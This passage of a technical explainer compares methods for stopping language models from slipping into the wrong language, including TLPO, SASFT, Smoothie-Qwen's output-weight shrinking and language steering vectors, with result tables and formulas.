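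This experiment had no SFT comparison, so it can't show whether the penalty or fine-tuning in general caused the losses. *TLPO*, from Samsung SDS, makes that comparison. It fine-tuned four models to write Chinese, Arabic, Korean or Japanese, and averaged the results. It didn't count English words as contamination.

| Method | Clean answers | Average accuracy | English school mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
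| Original models | 96.7% | 58.4% | 78.5% |
| SFT | 99.1% | 50.7% | 59.4% |
| DPO | 98.3% | 55.9% | 75.1% |
| ORPO | 97.3% | 55.1% | 73.1% |
| Token-level updates | 99.2% | 58.1% | 79.6% |

SFT reduced accuracy the most even though it has no penalty for foreign words, so the penalty is probably not the main cause of the damage. More plausibly, SFT does harm by making an already capable chatbot imitate new answers, some of which may be worse than its own. Lee and colleagues may have seen no loss because their models were less capable to begin with and their accuracy test was easier.

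The mathematics column also shows that fine-tuning a model to write cleaner Korean or Arabic can make it worse at math problems in English. A developer should therefore test abilities unrelated to the target language.

### Correcting only the wrong token

The last row of the table is the method that *TLPO* proposes. The model writes an answer, and a program finds the first token in the wrong language. If there is none, the program skips the answer. Otherwise it takes the 16 most likely tokens at that position and gives each a reward $R_i$, depending on whether it leads to foreign text. Each token's training signal is

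$$A_i = \frac{p_i\,(R_i-\mu)}{Z}$$

where $p_i$ is the token's probability, $\mu$ is the average reward weighted by probability, and $Z$ scales the signals so that their sizes add up to 1. A positive signal makes a token more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

In "check ___ the array", with the same four candidates as before, the new method gives داخل a signal of −0.50, "inside" +0.39, "within" +0.09 and "through" +0.02. It raises all the English candidates in proportion to their original probabilities, which helps preserve the model's preferences among them. Ordinary training on "inside" would instead lower "within" more than it lowers داخل.

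Updating 16 tokens also made other foreign tokens less likely, which matters because training separately on each of the thousands of foreign tokens in a vocabulary would take far too long.

The Samsung team also tried rewarding whole answers, with +1 for a clean answer and −1 for a contaminated one. The answers kept getting shorter, so the team left this method out of the comparison. The models may have learned to write less because a shorter answer has fewer places where a foreign word can appear.

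When the team also counted English words as errors, the token-level method raised the share of clean answers from 63.3% to 77.6% but lowered average accuracy by 2.1 percentage points, compared with 0.3 when English was allowed. *TLPO* attributes the larger drop to models' reliance on English for knowledge and reasoning. Removing Arabic or Thai from English answers might reduce accuracy less, since English answers rarely need them, but the study didn't test this.

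### Keeping a language feature low

*SASFT* adds a penalty on the model's internal state rather than on its output. Suppressing a model's Chinese feature while it writes reduces switching to Chinese, and SASFT trains the model to keep the feature low by itself, using the extra loss

$$L_{\text{reduce}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(0,\; f_s(x)-\alpha_s\big)\Big]$$

Here $f_s(x)$ is the pre-activation of feature $s$ at a token, and $\alpha_s$ is the feature's usual average in the language of the training text. The average runs over text in languages other than Chinese. Suppose that a Chinese feature averages −1 on Thai text. A value of 2 at a Thai token adds 3 to the penalty, while a value of −1.5 adds nothing. The total loss is

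$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda L_{\text{reduce}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The team used two features in each of the last two layers.

They compared this with a more direct penalty on the total probability of tokens in the unwanted language. The table shows the share of answers that contained unwanted Chinese or Korean after training on about 110,000 examples.

| Model | Chinese, SFT | Chinese, token penalty | Chinese, SASFT | Korean, SFT | Korean, SASFT |
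| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.68% | 0.66% | 0.32% | 1.06% | 0.34% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.80% | 0.78% | 0.34% | 0.50% | 0.24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48% | 0.39% | 0.32% | 0.37% | 0.20% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.68% | 0.49% | 0.31% | 0.23% | 0.02% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.83% | 0.76% | 0.62% | 0.25% | 0.05% |

The direct penalty may have had less effect because its push on each foreign token is nearly proportional to the token's probability, so it fades as the token becomes unlikely. The feature penalty keeps acting as long as the feature is above its usual level, however unlikely the token is.

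Across both training set sizes, SASFT cut contamination by more than half relative to SFT in 23 of 30 cases. It was least effective against Chinese, achieving that reduction in five of ten cases, compared with all ten for Russian. A language consistency reward like DeepSeek-R1's was less reliable, and in one case raised Llama's rate of unwanted Korean from 0.37% to 0.95%.

The extra loss had little effect on other abilities. Averaged over seven test scores, the change ranged from a drop of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.7, depending on the model. Individual scores varied more. Qwen3 8B fell 2.9 points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible sentence endings, and Llama gained 4.1 on programming. These changes are relative to SFT on the same data, starting from base models, so they measure the effect of adding the extra loss to fine-tuning, not what a finished chatbot would lose from the whole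 process.

Nearly half of the training examples were in English, but the main contamination tests had no English prompts. The team included English in an exploratory test, then replaced languages that had low contamination rates with ones where switching was more common. This choice makes differences between methods easier to measure, but leaves the methods' effect on English answers unknown.

### Shrinking the output weights

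Some methods change a model without retraining it. A developer can switch off the neurons behind wrong-language tokens or shorten the tokens' output vectors. In *Smoothie-Qwen*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) shortened the vectors of Chinese tokens in Qwen models. Multiplying a token's vector by 0.5 halves its logit.

The method gives each token a risk score $r$. Chinese tokens get 1 and tokens with no connection to Chinese get 0. A token that holds part of a character gets a score based on how often it forms a Chinese character when a program combines it with other tokens. The method then multiplies each vector by

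$$S = 1-(1-m)\,\frac{\log\big(1+(k-1)r\big)}{\log k}$$

The recommended settings, $m = 0.5$ and $k = 10$, halve the vectors of Chinese tokens. A piece that forms a Chinese character in 12 of 100 combinations has $r = 0.12$, and its vector shrinks by only 16%.

If a Chinese word replaced داخل in the code comment and had the same logit of 5.0, the edit would halve its logit to 2.5 and lower its probability from 1.4% to 0.12%. But halving a negative logit raises it. A token whose logit rises from −10 to −5 becomes about 150 times as likely relative to the unchanged tokens. Ji and colleagues report that Chinese tokens overwhelmingly have positive logits, so they consider this problem largely theoretical.

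The paper's main claim is that the edit reduces "unintended" Chinese by over 95%. That figure comes from Korean prompts that ask for Chinese, such as "What is 'refrigerator' in Chinese?" The score for avoiding Chinese rose from 19% to 95% on these prompts, so the edit mostly stopped the model from giving the answer the user wanted.

Ordinary Korean answers had little room for improvement. After the edit, the score was still 99.5% on computer science questions and had risen from 99% to 100% on industrial engineering questions. That rise may be only two answers, since all the scores are multiples of half a percentage point, which would fit a sample of 200 questions. Accuracy changed by no more than one percentage point on either subject.

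English output appears only in a few examples. When a user asked in English for the numbers one to three in Chinese, the edited model gave their pronunciation in Latin letters without the characters. In another example, weakening Chinese without blocking it produced the kind of mixed text that the edit was meant to prevent. When asked for Python code with Chinese comments, the model wrote mostly English, but one comment began in Chinese and continued with "modulus operator".

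dnotitia's *Smoothie Qwen* is a ready-made version of Qwen3-8B with 27,564 shortened vectors. Its list of characters includes Chinese punctuation but not the two Japanese syllabaries. A developer can run it like any other model, without adding a mask to the serving software. To get normal Chinese back for a translation, though, the developer would have to load the original model.

### Adding a language vector

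Another approach changes the hidden state while the model writes. A developer finds a direction $v$ associated with the desired language and adds it to the hidden state $h$:

$$h' = h+\alpha v$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ controls the strength. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) finds these vectors using the same texts in several languages. Because the translations share the same meaning, consistent differences between their hidden states should mostly reflect language.

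ReCoVeR can add the vectors by a fixed rule or learn how to apply them. In tests on three benchmarks and 18 languages, it reduced language confusion both when the answer was expected in the prompt's language and when the user asked for another. Unlike earlier methods of this kind, it also preserved performance on other tasks.

A language vector seems best suited to a model that answers entirely in the wrong language. A model that slips into Arabic for one word already strongly favours English, so adding more of the English direction may not help at that position. Suppressing the unwanted language is more direct, as in the *Qwen-Scope* example where removing a Chinese feature kept Chinese text out of an English answer.

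### Who can use these methods

Developers of open-weight models such as Qwen, Llama and Gemma can use all of these methods. SASFT also needs a sparse autoencoder for the model, but researchers have published these for several model families. *Qwen-Scope* includes them for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models and uses an extra loss similar to SASFT's. Ordinary fine-tuning on SASFT's smaller datasets took 40 minutes to 11 hours on a machine with eight data-center GPUs. Shortening output vectors requires no training.

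For stray Arabic or Chinese in English answers, a fixed mask is easier than retraining and doesn't risk damaging the model's other abilities. Retraining could be more useful for Spanish words in English, which a mask can't block. SASFT might work for these because its penalty acts on a language feature rather than a list of characters. Its developers tested only Chinese, Korean and Russian, partly because a program can easily recognize their scripts.

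Users of closed models can't edit the weights or add a training loss for internal features. If the company allows fine-tuning, they can try training the model on clean English answers, but they should check its accuracy before and after. Otherwise they depend on the company to repair its training data or release a better version, as DeepSeek did with V3.1-Terminus.
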